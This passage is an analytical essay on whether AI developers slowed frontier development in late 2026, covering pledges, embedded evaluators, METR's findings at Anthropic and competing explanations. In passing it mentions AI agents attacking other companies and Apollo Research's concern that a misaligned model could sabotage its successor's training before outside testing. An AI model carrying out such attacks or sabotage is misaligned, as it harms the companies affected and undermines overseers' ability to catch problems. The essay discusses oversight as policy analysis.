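| Company and date | Promised or did alone | Made conditional on others, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | No slowdown | A pause, if developers in several countries stopped too |
| OpenAI, July | Paused training after its agents' attack, according to Altman | An international system for limiting pace |
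| Anthropic, September | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Limits on pace, first among democracies and then worldwide |
| OpenAI, September | The same kind of evaluators | When and how to slow down |
| Google DeepMind and xAI, September | Nothing specific | When and how to slow down |
| Signatories of the White House accord, September | Four layers of control | Possible future laws; nothing on pace |
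| Anthropic, November | Delayed training its next model; a waiting period before using new models in research; a pause in launches | A legal speed limit and pacing across the industry |

Altman went further than the others by saying that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, though he welcomed federal standards, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic was more cautious in its October prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would bring in evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the whole industry did.

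By the end of November Anthropic had gone further and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei revealed in his second essay. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

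He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and compared with such a lead, it is. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks. But the delay is small compared with the recent increase in speed. A company that worked at double its former rate but stopped completely for six weeks would still make 92 weeks' worth of its former progress in a year. And a company that delays pretraining doesn't stop completely, because its researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models.

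Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. If the company trained such a model every 60 days, and each one let researchers work 10% faster than the last, using the older model for the first 14 days would reduce their average speed by only about 2%. Amodei fairly describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit.

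He wants Congress to make such steps compulsory for everyone. The legislation he outlines would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and developers that complied could still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

### Evaluators inside the companies

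Developers in an assurance game need to know whether their rivals have really slowed down. In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators are meant to provide that information. They work in a developer's offices, with company badges and laptops, and can watch models during training and talk to staff. Amodei compares them to the officials some regulators place inside banks.

Outside testers previously tended to receive only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company is using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research hopes to provide embedded evaluators and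 so stands to benefit from the idea, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument, because the attack arose long before any final test.

Anthropic moved quickly to bring in evaluators. On 18 September it announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting company, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from the METR team's reports, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees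 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts people from AI labs. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. These are strong objections to relying on METR to restrain Anthropic, but weaker objections to using it as a source of information, since an observer with no power over a company can still publish something the company would rather leave out.

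OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It also called them a first phase, so it may still provide the remaining access.

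### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November is the most detailed outside evidence about any developer's speed. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

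Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models. The public evidence alone would support a much smaller acceleration. METR's judgement that the pace had roughly doubled also rested on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

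METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The models still could not make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

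Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a company's overall pace takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns a normal year's ninefold gain into an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

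Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that computing power matters about as much as labor, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work researchers do. Tripling progress would then require nine times as much work. Ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Her guess is very uncertain, but staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

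*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) sets METR's result beside Amodei's essay. The result is almost no evidence about whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay, because METR compared the year since October 2025 with an earlier period, and its staff finished less than seven weeks after the essay appeared. They measured the acceleration that Amodei gave as his first reason for wanting to slow down. The dates therefore do not support the conclusion, which many readers will have drawn, that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

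METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Repeating such a check every few months would show whether a company that calls for more safety work is devoting computing power to it.

### The threshold announcement

Anthropic was slow to tell the public how close it was to its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which depends on a doubling of the pace. In August it publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly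 two" would have told readers more.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that the company had already met it. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, about two months after Amodei had called for a slower pace and more than two weeks before the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining.

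Anthropic's spending had not suggested a slowdown either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that spending $5 billion on short-term computing turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. Anthropic may have needed much of that capacity to serve customers. Most of the quarter was also over before Amodei's essay, so the loss is better evidence of how fast the company was expanding when he wrote it than of what it did afterward.

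The best public models kept improving too, and the longest time horizon among them roughly doubled between February and November. But developers train models for months before releasing them, so the models available in November mostly reflected decisions made before the September calls.

### How the explanations fared

The rapid agreement in September fits the view that safety promises are signals. A company that wants to look responsible should quickly match a rival's gesture, preferably without giving up much. Musk and Hassabis committed to nothing specific, and OpenAI's agreements with evaluators offered less than Altman had promised. The companies also had an attentive audience, with midterm elections 51 days away and legislators calling for action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose.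 But sincere executives who had just watched AI agents attack other companies might have responded the same way.

If competition is making the companies move fast, they should want a joint slowdown but hesitate to start one. Most of what happened in the autumn fits that prediction, including the effort to let outsiders verify what each company is doing. Anthropic's decision to delay a model alone does not fit the strictest version of the theory, in which a company always gains by going faster. But a company that is a few months ahead can delay by six weeks and keep its lead, so competition could still limit how much it slows down. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind will follow or use the time to catch up.

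If developers go ahead because they believe it is safer, we would expect them to slow down only as much as they can without letting less careful rivals take the lead. Amodei wrote almost exactly this in September, when he said that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Anthropic then chose a delay shorter than the usual gap between developers and used it for security and alignment. This closely fits the explanation, but the explanation is hard to refute because a company can always say that its lead is too small for a longer delay.

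The White House accord is consistent with the view that pledges never required companies to slow down. A company could set up all four layers of control and still develop models as fast as its auditors could work. But that view alone doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed a model when none of its current pledges required it to.

The lack of enforcement helps explain why OpenAI could offer its evaluators less than Altman had promised. It does not explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September or why Anthropic delayed pretraining, since no law would have punished either company simply for going ahead. OpenAI did face a state investigation. Anthropic faced political pressure, but its delay looks more voluntary than OpenAI's cancellation.

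If investors set the pace of development, the companies should have kept expanding while their executives talked about restraint. OpenAI postponed its share listing, but in the same month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Anthropic disclosed its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, people who had relied on it would not have expected the company to slow down alone. The six-week delay therefore counts against the idea that investors set the pace, unless it was too short for them to mind.

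### Why the test is still weak

Competition law could have prevented a joint slowdown even if every company wanted one, because rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly may look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. But the law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, so it does not excuse a failure to take independent steps like Anthropic's.

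China makes the companies' motives harder to read. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody there was having similar doubts. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a White House hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. A company that fears losing to China and one that uses China as an excuse would therefore both keep going.

The companies have also never agreed on how to measure their pace. Counting new products would be misleading, because developers have more capable models internally than they sell to the public. Mowshowitz points out that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Now that the company has paused general releases of new advanced models, its public models could stop improving while its internal ones continue to advance. Outsiders might then wrongly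 conclude that its progress had paused.

Even a good measure would not show how fast the companies would have moved without the calls. Repeating METR's assessment at several developers in 2027 would help, especially if some had slowed down and others had not. But AI assistance is also speeding up development, which could hide a slowdown. If AI assistance would have raised Anthropic's speed from two to three times the old rate, but the company held its speed at two, its models' scores would keep rising as fast as they did before Amodei asked everyone to slow down.
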